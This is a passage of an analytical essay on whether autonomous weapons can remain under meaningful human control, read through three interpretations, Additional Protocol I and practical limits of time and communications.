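Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates. It can mean detecting that something is there, confirming that an object is the specific target a person chose earlier, or matching an object to a profile, which is now the dominant sense. Some delegations also use it for building that profile before launch, and others for the legal finding that an object is a military objective. People necessarily build the profile, even for the most autonomous weapon now in service, but the radar munition's software does the matching.

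Selection also takes place over several stages. In NATO's procedure, the alliance's governing council first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Staff then collect information on individual candidates, check whether they are lawful targets, nominate some and rank them. Immediately before a strike, someone must confirm that the object is a valid target. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in an autonomous weapon, and would have preferred the group to return to "select and engage", with "select" covering both.

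This rules out the simplest version of the argument, because people do intervene in identification and selection in the broad sense. But a more careful opponent can point out that the munition's software makes the final match to a particular emitter without human involvement. If that match is a stage, the contradiction returns. It clearly is a stage under the every-step reading. Under the life-cycle reading, the match is one event within the period of use, and an officer who limits the search area at the start of that period has already exercised the control the standard requires.

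### Control without intervention

The fourth premise is doubtful even in everyday cases. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has some control over the car even during a lesson in which she never touches the pedal, because she could use it. American policy treats weapons in the same way. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) quotes the Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons, which expressly includes weapons that operators can override, provided that the weapons can select and engage targets without further input. By that definition, a weapon can be autonomous and still satisfy the continuous reading, at least if the operator has time to use the override.

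Someone who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees and goes to bed controls the room's temperature without being ready to intervene. The ICRC's account of control is similar because it concerns the weapon's effects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) urged states to keep the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also defended the draft's detailed measures for human judgement and control, and its requirement to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions, which the ICRC considers essential to meaningful human control. An officer who sends the radar munition over an empty desert for half an hour, with a short list of military radars, has controlled its effects if she would accept every strike it could make there.

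But a battlefield is less predictable than a bedroom, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but by the afternoon it may be carrying schoolchildren again. The chair's earlier drafts had contained this restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. Without it, a user could tightly limit when and where a weapon operates and still have little idea what the weapon will destroy.

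Sari thinks the ICRC's position also leads to the contradiction. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements about an attack and cannot delegate them to a machine. But nobody can confirm the status of a particular object before the weapon has found it, and by then only the machine is there. Sari argues that the position, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. A few commentators accept this conclusion, but the ICRC recommends banning only unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and restricting the rest. It avoids the conclusion by asking users to judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation. This makes the ICRC's answer to the fourth premise consistent, but it confines the use of autonomous weapons to very narrow limits.

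### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018. They started from "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will and responsibility. As Devitt (2021) summarises it in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a person has guidance control over an action if she can reason about it beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and decides through her own reasoning, without coercion or manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to systems in which people and machines act together, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

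The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. One test is to change a fact that would matter to those people and ask whether the system's behaviour would change too. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. It tracks whether a hostile radar is active, which is an important part of the reason for attacking it. If the same radar stands beside a clinic, the officers deploying the weapon have a strong reason to hold back, but the Harpy cannot respond to that reason because it only matches signals. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, compares camera images with learned features of target types. These features are only proxies for the facts that matter legally,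 so its tracking can fail in more ways.

The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. An officer who has trained with the Harpy and drawn its search area satisfies this condition. The condition fails if a conscript launches the munition without ever having read its manual, and nobody above him understands it either. Tracing is especially difficult in the networks that Sari describes, where one unit may own the sensor, another the software and a third the launcher, and none of them may have understood the combined system.

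Neither condition requires anyone to intervene while the weapon selects a target, so both contradict the fourth premise. More autonomy can even mean more control. If a child walks into a building after a missile has been launched at it, a missile that can detect the child and turn away behaves more in line with its users' reasons than one that flies on. Devitt discusses this case and finds it just for the missile to abort.

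But Devitt hesitates to call this control. She writes that an arrow with automatic stabilisers that return it to its programmed path is "not controlled by a human", although it acts in line with human intent. Her hesitation is reasonable, because a weapon that tracked its users' reasons perfectly might still leave them with no way to stop it, and they would discover this only if they changed their minds. Tracking and tracing describe what makes a weapon an acceptable instrument of someone's will, but a government that asks for control may want a person to be able to stop the weapon.

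These conditions do not make approval easy either. Devitt reports an argument that autonomous weapons should be banned because they cannot track the reasoning the law requires about necessity, distinction and proportionality. If this is correct, an unsupervised weapon in a town fails the tracking condition. It would be excluded because of the limits of current machines, not because of a logical contradiction, so the verdict could change as machines improve.

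### Command instead of control

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to require command instead of control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and they prefer "meaningful human command". Their model is Australian doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability as the elements of command. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

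The proposal builds on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, sets the constraints and the acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. A captain who decides for himself where to put a machine gun is still under the colonel's command. Since subordinates are supposed to act on their own, command and autonomy do not conflict.

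Devitt's 2023 chapter proposes a procedure for this, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set out their treatment for a time when they can no longer decide. Officers would draw up an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon. They would first work with the weapon in trials and simulations, slowing down engagements that are too fast for a human to follow and speeding up patrols that are too slow to hold anyone's attention. With that experience, they would authorise particular future actions while they still had time to think. Devitt leaves open the legal limits for each weapon.

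A directive of this kind would improve on an officer's hurried decision just before launch. But people could not change the outcome during the attack, so the directive would not meet Article 36's original demand for control "over individual attacks".

The comparison with subordinates is also weak, because mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant ordered to destroy enemy radars knows that the colonel would not want him to hit a clinic, even if the order doesn't mention one. He can also refuse an order, and a court can punish him. The munition's software has only its target profile and programmed limits. The medical comparison is weaker still, because a patient's directive concerns her own body, whereas the people in a munition's search area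 have not consented to its use.

### Four weapons under three readings

Suppose a treaty adopted one of the three readings, and that each weapon below had passed its tests and legal review and would otherwise be used lawfully.

| Weapon | Life-cycle reading | Every-step reading | Continuous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful while a sailor can stop it |
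| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Lawful within set limits | Unlawful | Unlawful unless an operator can call it off until impact |
| Drone that loses its link and hits the truck its pilot chose | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful once the link is lost |
| Sea mine that explodes on contact | Lawful within set limits, such as a timer | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The ship's gun is the best counterexample to the contradiction argument. The Phalanx, an American gun of this type that entered service in 1980, searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It is about as autonomous as a weapon can be in its narrow task, yet it satisfies the continuous reading if a sailor can suspend its fire. It does so only because that reading accepts a power to override as control. If the continuous reading required a person to direct the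 gun throughout, it too would make the gun's automatic mode unlawful.

A loitering munition that sends back an image and waits for approval could meet the every-step reading, but it would no longer select targets alone. One that dives unless someone aborts the attack would remain autonomous and could meet the continuous reading as long as the radio link held. The Harpy needs no human confirmation to attack, so it fails the every-step reading no matter how carefully its users define the search area.

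The drone shows that the contradiction argument also fails in the other direction. If the pilot determined the specific target, paragraph 25 does not cover the drone, even though nobody can stop it once the link is lost. If the continuous reading applied to all weapons, it would also forbid artillery, because no gunner can recall a shell. Its supporters therefore have to either confine it to autonomous weapons, in which case it would not apply to the drone, or allow a short period without control. If the drone's software searches for a second truck, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon in use and fails both strict readings.

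People disagree about whether sea mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC's definition covers them, but Sari, like the United States, excludes them because they typically react to contact or proximity without comparing targets. The exclusion is plausible for an old contact mine, but less so for a modern mine that compares a ship's sound with stored recordings before it explodes, since the Harpy does much the same with radar signals.

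The life-cycle reading is also harder to apply to a mine than to the other three weapons. The person who laid it may have gone home or died years before a ship arrives. It makes sense to call the mine controlled only if someone set limits that still work, such as a timer that disarms it. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines forbids unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, so it accepts a period without control but limits its length.

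Autonomy and human control at every stage therefore contradict each other under the every-step reading, at least for weapons that select targets on their own in the attack in question. They don't under the life-cycle reading, and under the continuous reading it depends on whether the power to override counts as human control.

### The case for an open ban

Some campaigners accept the conclusion but do not consider it an objection. In a 2018 statement published by Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks that humans must have meaningful control over selecting and engaging targets and over each attack. It wanted states to prohibit weapons that operate without this control. The campaign openly called this a ban and counted 26 countries in favour of one, although China had confirmed it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons.

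A state can coherently forbid attacks that nobody controls at the time. It may think that a person must look at each target, even at a military disadvantage, just as states gave up blinding lasers that might have been useful to them. But it would have to say which of the two strict readings it wants and what to do about the ship's gun, which could have an explicit exception. If the state proposes the ban openly, other governments can argue about these choices, but hiding it in the word "control" encourages them to sign and then adopt the life-cycle reading.

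In any case, the Geneva text is poorly suited to concealing a ban. During the final session in September 2026, Switzerland said it would judge the text partly by whether it kept the two-tier approach, according to another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). As Sari points out, that approach would make no sense if every weapon within the definition were unlawful. The UN Secretary-General has taken a similar approach. According to UNIDIR (2026), he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the law, and for regulation of all other types.

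Even Austria, one of the governments most insistent on control, assumes that some autonomous weapons can remain. At a preparatory meeting a week after the GGE adopted its report, Austria said that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the same speech, it asked for a protocol that would draw a line between the acceptable and the unacceptable. If no autonomous weapon could be under human control, none would be acceptable by Austria's standard, and there would be no line to draw.

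The ICRC argues directly for a narrower ban. Its August paper proposed prohibiting the development or use of autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of people, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. The GGE's draft did not include this prohibition. After the November review conference, the ICRC returned to the subject on its blog with *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Under the August proposal, the ship's gun could still fire at missiles and the Harpy could still hunt radars, but a munition that searches for people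 would be illegal even if an officer had set its limits very carefully.

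## Whether the law of armed conflict requires control, and at what moment

The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be new law, but governments disagree about whether a duty of human control would also be new. If existing law already requires control at every stage, a commander who launches a munition without it breaks the law even if the munition hits only enemy radars, and her government cannot escape the duty by staying out of a new treaty. If control is just one way of obeying other rules, as checking the speedometer is one way of obeying the speed limit, she has broken no rule.

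### Where a duty of control could come from

At the GGE's online meeting in May 2025, Varella recorded, the United States said that neither a treaty nor customary law contains a rule on human control. Customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally binding, matters here because the United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. The delegation accepted that controlling a weapon is one of several measures for complying with the law, and wanted the group to set out the existing rules and the measures that put them into practice.

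According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegations argue that existing law already demands human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. They prefer the term "judgement" to "control" partly because an operator can have control while exercising little or no judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American statement about an operator who may control every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. This is a good argument against control without judgement, but it doesn't show that judgement is enough without control, because an officer who judged well may still need some means of acting when the facts change later.

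Australia shares the American view of the law, although it supports the Geneva phrase as a compromise. It calls control a means of complying and not a separate requirement. The United Kingdom also conceded that the law does not deliberately require control, but said that control is essential for compliance, because people must be able to make informed judgements about these weapons and control their effects. If nobody can obey the rules of attack without some control, the law indirectly requires that much control. The GGE on LAWS took this approach in its December 2025 draft, under which judgement and control are "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with the law. But a duty derived in this way extends only as far as compliance demands, so anyone who wants it to cover every stage has to show that compliance requires control at each one.

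Austria sees a closer connection to existing law. It cited Article 57(2) and Rule 19 as provisions that link control to predictability. Rule 19, from the ICRC's study of customary law, requires parties to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC gave it the heading "Control during the execution of attacks", so lawyers were already using the word "control" for attacks under way. The heading is not itself a rule, however, and the United States rejected the comparison. Austria also argued that a new technology calls for a new concept, and that states have added to the law before, as with the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

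Mexico would rather agree on specific rules for the new weapons than impose a common understanding of the existing rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that in 2021 Mexico, Brazil and Chile observed that current law does not contain the concept of meaningful human control. The three governments thus agreed with the United States about the law as it stands, but concluded that states should change it. States are free to do so, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers while still disagreeing about whether existing rules allowed any use of them.

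The case that customary law already contains a separate duty of human control is weak. Governments that campaign for a new rule undermine the claim that it already exists, although a treaty can also write down existing custom. The consensus documents offer little support for such a duty. The GGE's guiding principles of 2019 call for a "responsible chain of human command and control", but to ensure accountability. To ensure lawful use, they rely on "human–machine interaction", which may take place "at various stages of the life cycle". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, report that the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from that year's report. The British and Austrian approach, which derives control from the rules of attack, is more promising. But SIPRI, a peace research institute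 in Stockholm, pointed out in 2023 that it remains partly unclear or disputed how those rules apply to autonomous weapons.

### Articles 36, 51 and 57

The relevant provisions of Additional Protocol I of 1977 address different people at different moments.

| Provision | Who must act | When | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: review of new weapons | The state | During study, development, acquisition or adoption | A human decision at one early stage |
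| Article 51(4): indiscriminate attacks | Nobody named | In every attack | Control over effects, at no particular stage |
| Article 51(5)(b): proportionality | Nobody named | Before the harm occurs | Judgement, at no particular stage |
| Article 57(1): constant care | Nobody named | Throughout military operations | Care at every stage of an operation |
| Article 57(2)(a): verification, choice of means, restraint | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Planning and decision | Judgement at these stages |
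| Article 57(2)(b): cancelling or suspending | Nobody named | As long as someone can stop the attack | Direct control late in an attack, where it exists |

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty may arise years before any attack, and it concerns a type of weapon rather than a particular target. To that extent it supports the life-cycle reading, but it does not settle whether anyone must watch the weapon in use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) correctly describes reviews as a legal obligation for "many states", because Article 36 binds only members of the protocol. The United States conducts reviews under its own directives. Any review is less useful if the weapon keeps learning after activation. The ICRC warns that such a weapon may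 apply force in ways its user did not foresee, in which case the weapon in use differs from the one the lawyers approved.

Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature unless people can use it lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. It says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". It also thinks complex swarms that rely on machine learning are likely to be indiscriminate, because a commander would have only probabilities to go by. The ICRC regards the GGE's draft ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects as an application of this existing rule.

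A commander can satisfy a duty to limit effects through indirect control, for example by confining the radar munition to an empty desert. The word "specific" in Article 51(4)(a) is harder to satisfy, because she doesn't know which radar the munition will strike. Read strictly, the article would require her to have a particular object in mind, and would outlaw every weapon that selects its own target. The ICRC does not read it so strictly, and accepts an advance assessment of all possible strikes.

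The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) compares the civilian harm that "may be expected" with the advantage "anticipated". Both terms refer to forecasts, which must be made before the harm occurs, but the rule does not limit how long before, and it does not mention a person. Some lawyers conclude that the law requires an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it, so a sufficiently capable machine might one day do it. The ICRC replies that these rules presuppose human judgement. Article 57 supports this view better than Article 51 does, because Article 57(2)(a) is expressly addressed to people who plan or decide on an attack.

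Article 57(1) comes closest to a duty at every stage, since it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) treats this as an obligation in its own right. It is also wider than the rest of the article, because "military operations" include troop movements, manoeuvres and withdrawals as well as attacks. A launcher's crew must therefore take care from the moment they leave their base. But taking care does not require control. Parents can take care of a child at school by choosing the school well and staying near a phone, without directing what the child does there.

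Under Article 57(2)(a), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Quéguiner adds that if time passes between the decision and the attack, they must update their information in case the target has changed character. He does not expect them to see the target themselves, since most planners rely on intelligence and reconnaissance services. Sari examines what the duty requires when planners leave selection to a weapon. He argues that selection is a gradual narrowing of candidates. If so, planners could verify a class of objects early and rely on a sensor for the last step. This is plausible for military radars, but much less so for trucks, whose status can change.

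Article 57(2)(b) gives the best support for requiring control late in an attack. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or is specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters did not specify who must do this, but Quéguiner reads the duty as binding people at all levels, especially those carrying out the attack. The duty can apply even after launch. In April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO told journalists that a pilot had fired at an enemy radar, noticed a church beside it, and steered the weapon away to explode in the woods. The radar munition attacks the same kind of target, but without a radio link nobody could steer it away after launch.

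It is debatable whether the lack of a link violates the article. The duty to cancel arises only "if it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, and nothing can become apparent to a crew that has lost sight of its weapon. Artillery shells are lawful although nobody can call them back, which also counts against requiring a link. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas a munition may search for hours, so the comparison gets weaker the longer the munition flies. It would also be strange if armed forces could avoid the duty to cancel by making sure they never find out what is happening.

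The duty to choose suitable means, in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), may fill part of this gap. Quéguiner argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons available, but must use the precise weapons they already own when doing so is practicable and would spare civilians. Other lawyers reject even this limited duty. If Quéguiner is right, an officer who has two suitable munitions but can recall only one of them should choose that one when civilians might appear. The law would then require late control from armed forces that already have the equipment for it.

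These provisions matter less for the ship's gun. Under Article 49(3), they apply to warfare at sea only if it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For operations at sea and in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions". A gun that fires at missiles far from the coast falls mainly under that general standard.

None of the three articles requires a person to approve each selection, so they do not support the every-step reading. Article 57(2)(b) partly supports the continuous reading, but only where people can still learn of a change and stop the attack. The life-cycle reading fits the articles best, although they impose different duties at different times and contain no general duty of control connecting them.

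### What counts as one attack

Most of these duties apply to each attack, so their reach depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 49(1) defines any violent act against the enemy as an attack, whether offensive or defensive, but this definition does not explain how to count attacks. The Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international criminal law, cites an ICRC commentary that describes an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. It also cites judgments of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that use the phrase "course of conduct". Both descriptions allow several shots to belong to one attack, but neither specifies how far apart the shots may be.

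Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) examines the consequences of defining an attack in different ways. If every shot is an attack, the commander has to judge every shot and no autonomous weapon can comply. If every activation is an attack, a single judgement covers everything the weapon does afterwards, even over a month. Kwik rejects both extremes and treats engagements that are close together in time and space as one attack. The grouping determines how often a commander has to verify targets or consider cancelling, and which engagements she may weigh together for proportionality. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises the argument with a scenario that contains eight attacks if each target counts as one. On Kwik's approach, three radars hit within two minutes on one airfield would probably be one attack, while three hit over an hour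 in separate valleys would probably be three. The approach is sensible, but two commanders could still group the same engagements differently.

Grouping strikes into one attack can change the result of the proportionality test. Quéguiner gives the example of an order to destroy all the bridges over a river. Destroying one bridge achieves little if the enemy can cross at the next, so planners can see the advantage only by considering the whole operation. Similarly, aircraft may need a gap in the air defences that opens only once all three radars are destroyed. An officer who treats the three strikes as one attack can weigh the civilian harm near the first radar against the value of the whole gap, but if she treats them separately, she can count only the value of destroying that radar.

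Quéguiner argues that this reasoning does not excuse everyone below the planners. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under a bridge must at least suspend his attack, even if the operation as a whole was proportionate when the staff planned it. Article 51(5)(a) also limits grouping by forbidding bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A munition that hits each radar precisely does not bombard an area, but the rule suggests that attackers may not merge targets in populated places just for convenience.

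The ICRC, by contrast, holds that a weapon makes a new attack each time it selects and engages a person or object, but that each of these attacks begins at activation. A weapon that engages three radars therefore makes three attacks, all of which began at launch. The ICRC's first reason for dating attacks from activation is that people have to make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. Its second is that several rules in Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on mines, apply when someone lays a mine, not when it explodes.

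The first reason will not convince anyone who thinks the law requires a later assessment, because they can conclude instead that weapons which make that assessment impossible are unlawful. The second is stronger because it shows that states have already treated the placing of a weapon as the decisive moment. The ICRC's view also implies that if an attack lasts from launch to impact, the duty to cancel it lasts just as long, which supporters of early control may not welcome. If the attack began only when the munition locked onto a signal, the duty would last a few seconds and hardly anyone could perform it.

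### Judging beforehand or at the time

Human Rights Watch bases its demand for control "at the time of attack" on proportionality, because a user has to decide, in a rapidly changing environment, whether civilian harm would be excessive. It argued in 2021 that small changes in the facts can alter the lawful response, and that nobody can program a machine for the infinite situations it might meet. Germany and Australia think that earlier control is mostly enough. If the ICRC is right about when an attack begins, a judgement at launch is a judgement "at the time of attack", and all of them could accept the phrase while still disagreeing about whether that judgement is enough for a munition that strikes three hours later.

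Human Rights Watch has to assume that important facts often change between launch and strike, and that limits on area, time and targets cannot contain the consequences. It also has to assume that a person would know more at the time of the strike and could act on that knowledge, which is less obvious. An officer who sees a blurred image for four seconds may judge worse than a staff that had all morning, and cannot act on a better judgement if the radio link is lost.

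Germany and Australia have to assume that a forecast can cover everything that might reasonably happen up to the last possible strike. The weapon must also stay in its area and stop when its time is up. They also have to read Article 57(2)(b) as a duty to use whatever ability to cancel exists, not to preserve that ability throughout the attack.

The wording of the protocol partly supports each side. "May be expected" in the proportionality rule favours the German and Australian view, because it refers to a forecast. The definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) favours Human Rights Watch's view, because it requires that destroying the object offer a military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If soldiers have left a farmhouse by the time the munition arrives, it strikes a civilian building, even if the commander had good reason to expect otherwise and is not to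 blame. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would make such a change in a target's status unlikely, but civilians could still approach a target such as a radar.

### An illustration of an ageing judgement

This example uses invented numbers. A commander establishes that an area contains no civilians and launches a munition. Civilians then enter at random, on average one every 30 minutes. Each additional minute reduces the chance that nobody has entered by the same proportion, a little over 3%, so the chance after t minutes is exp(-t/30). The table compares this area with a more remote one, where a civilian enters on average once a day.

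| Time since the judgement | One arrival every 30 minutes | One arrival a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 99% |
| 40 minutes | 26% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 92% |

A time limit can replace later control only while the earlier judgement remains valid. If the commander wants to be 95% sure that nobody has entered, she can rely on her judgement for about a minute and a half in the busier area and 74 minutes in the remote one. By this measure, the radar munition's forty-minute flight would be acceptable in the remote area but much too long in the busier one. A single maximum flight time for all places would therefore be too strict for some and too generous for others. If someone can observe the area and call the munition back, the time limit starts again with each new observation. Observation alone would show the commander that her judgement was out of date,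 but she would have no way to act on it.

The calculation assumes that the area was empty at launch and that people arrive independently at a constant rate. Families travel together, so the area would stay empty for longer at the same average number of people. A market, an evacuation, or people running to help after the munition's first explosion could fill it much sooner. The percentages also do not measure the risk of harm, since someone who enters the area may never come near a radar, and the law does not require the area to be empty.

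A more careful commander would allow for people entering the area. For a two-hour search of the busier area, she would expect about four people to enter, estimate how likely they were to be near a radar when the munition struck, and ask whether the expected harm was excessive. An arrival would then not invalidate her judgement. The ICRC similarly requires users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes, and this reasoning is probably the best defence of the German and Australian position. But it depends on her estimate of the arrivals. If the destruction of a bridge elsewhere sends a column of refugees through the area halfway through the search, the estimate is wrong, and only someone who hears about it and can still reach the munition can prevent the harm.

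## Whether people can exercise control at every stage

The practical objection to requiring control at every stage is that people in combat often lack the time, communications or attention to exercise it. To spare the refugees in that example, someone would have to hear about them in time, still have a working link to the munition, and not be busy with other weapons. These shortages affect different weapons, and they do not count equally against the three readings.

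### Time

The ship's gun is the usual example. Suppose a missile skims the waves towards a ship and the radar picks it up 15 km away. The crew must engage it before it comes within 2 km, because even a damaged missile may have enough momentum to reach the ship. The crew can decide only while the missile covers the 13 km in between, which takes about 43 seconds at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, or about 14 seconds at 900 metres per second. If eight missiles arrive together and one operator has to decide on each separately, she has about 5 seconds for each slow missile or 2 for each fast one.

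The first two rows of this table give the illustration, and each of the others changes an assumption.

| Assumption | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at 15 km, engaged by 2 km | 43 s | 14 s |
| The same, with eight missiles and one operator | 5 s each | 2 s each |
| Seen as soon as it clears the horizon, at 28 km | 87 s | 29 s |
| Interceptor needs almost 6 s to reach 2 km | 38 s | 9 s |
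| Phalanx gun: ranks threats at 9.1 km, engages at 3.6 km | 18 s | 6 s |

The detection range of 15 km is somewhat pessimistic, since a radar 20 metres above the water can in principle detect a missile flying at 6 metres from about 28 km away. But the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) warns that surface-skimming missiles may escape detection until they are very close. The higher speed is realistic. RANE's *United States* (2008) describes a Russian missile whose last stage flies about 20 feet above the sea and covers the final 10 miles in just over 20 seconds, or roughly 800 metres per second.

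Assuming that the crew can wait until the missile is 2 km away gives them too much time, because an interceptor has to fly to its target. The Sea Sparrow, a short-range defensive missile, averages 350 metres per second according to the National Academies, so it needs almost six seconds to cover 2 km. The Phalanx leaves even less time. According to *Description for Phalanx* on NavWeaps, a naval gun reference site, one version of the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600. Eight missiles are also more than some guns can handle. NavWeaps reports that the Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun, engages the four most urgent targets and fires at each for about 0.2 seconds. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* gives a reported time of 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. A sailor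 could switch such a gun off between attacks but could not interrupt a 0.2-second burst.

People can nevertheless decide quickly about a single missile. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* reproduces a CBS report from early 2024 on American destroyers defending ships against missiles from Yemen. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile. The captain of the USS Mason said his crew could see such a missile one to two minutes out, which gave him time to prepare for that decision. Four warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles. People can therefore approve each engagement against some very fast weapons, at least if the crew is ready and the missiles come one at a time. If each decision takes nine seconds, the operator in the illustration could handle four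 of the eight slow missiles but only one of the fast ones.

A captain could save time by approving fire against a whole group of incoming missiles with one order. This would probably count as a single attack in law, since the engagements are so close together. But the software would then decide which radar contacts belong to the group, so the captain would not have approved each selection. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) distinguish weapons that need a person's approval before firing from weapons that fire unless a person vetoes the attack within a set time. They argue that at machine speed the first arrangement turns into the second, because the operator can do little more than let the proposed attack go ahead. They quote a British minister who assured the House of Lords in 2014 that a human had to authorise weapons release even for the Phalanx. When the operator has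 only six seconds to respond to a missile, that authorisation can hardly be more than a decision to leave the automatic mode on.

The American navy built these guns for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). People therefore have too little time to meet the every-step reading when defending against fast or massed missiles. They also cannot meet the continuous reading if it requires constant direction. If it requires only a power to override, they can meet it formally, but that power gives a sailor little real influence over a missile already within range. The shortage of time does not affect the life-cycle reading.

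A person may still have time to approve a loitering munition's target. If the munition searches for forty minutes, a thirty-second review adds about 1% to that time. The delay matters more if the radar's crew can switch it off and drive away, but even then the attacker misses a target rather than losing a ship.

### Communications

A pilot who steers a drone by video depends on two radio links, one that carries the picture back and one that carries commands to the drone. A jammer drowns these signals in noise on the same frequencies. It works best when the drone is close to it, because a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from a truck carrying a jammer, and both transmitters are equally powerful, the two signals reach the drone at the same strength when it is halfway there. When the drone is 500 metres from the truck, it is nineteen times closer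 to the jammer than to the pilot, and the noise is about 360 times stronger than the commands. Hills and buildings make this worse by blocking the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail as the drone nears the truck, when the pilot most wants to see who is standing next to it.

This has created strong demand in Ukraine for terminal guidance, software that lets a drone reach the target its pilot chose even without a link to the pilot. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill. Jamming was only one of the causes. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10 to 20% to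 around 70 to 80%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but the gain explains why armies want the technology.

Manufacturers make more specific promises. Auterion, which sells drone software, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. It said the kits let drones hit moving targets up to a kilometre away despite jamming. The size of the order shows that the technology had gone beyond prototypes, but not how often the drones hit their targets or the wrong thing.

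*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that people usually approve strikes by loitering munitions, although some of these weapons appear able to apply force without approval. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) told the GGE in March 2024 that algorithms already assisted decisions and even engagements in Ukraine and Gaza, with varying human oversight. GCSP (2024) judged that battlefield pressures were stronger than the ethical pressures holding such weapons back.

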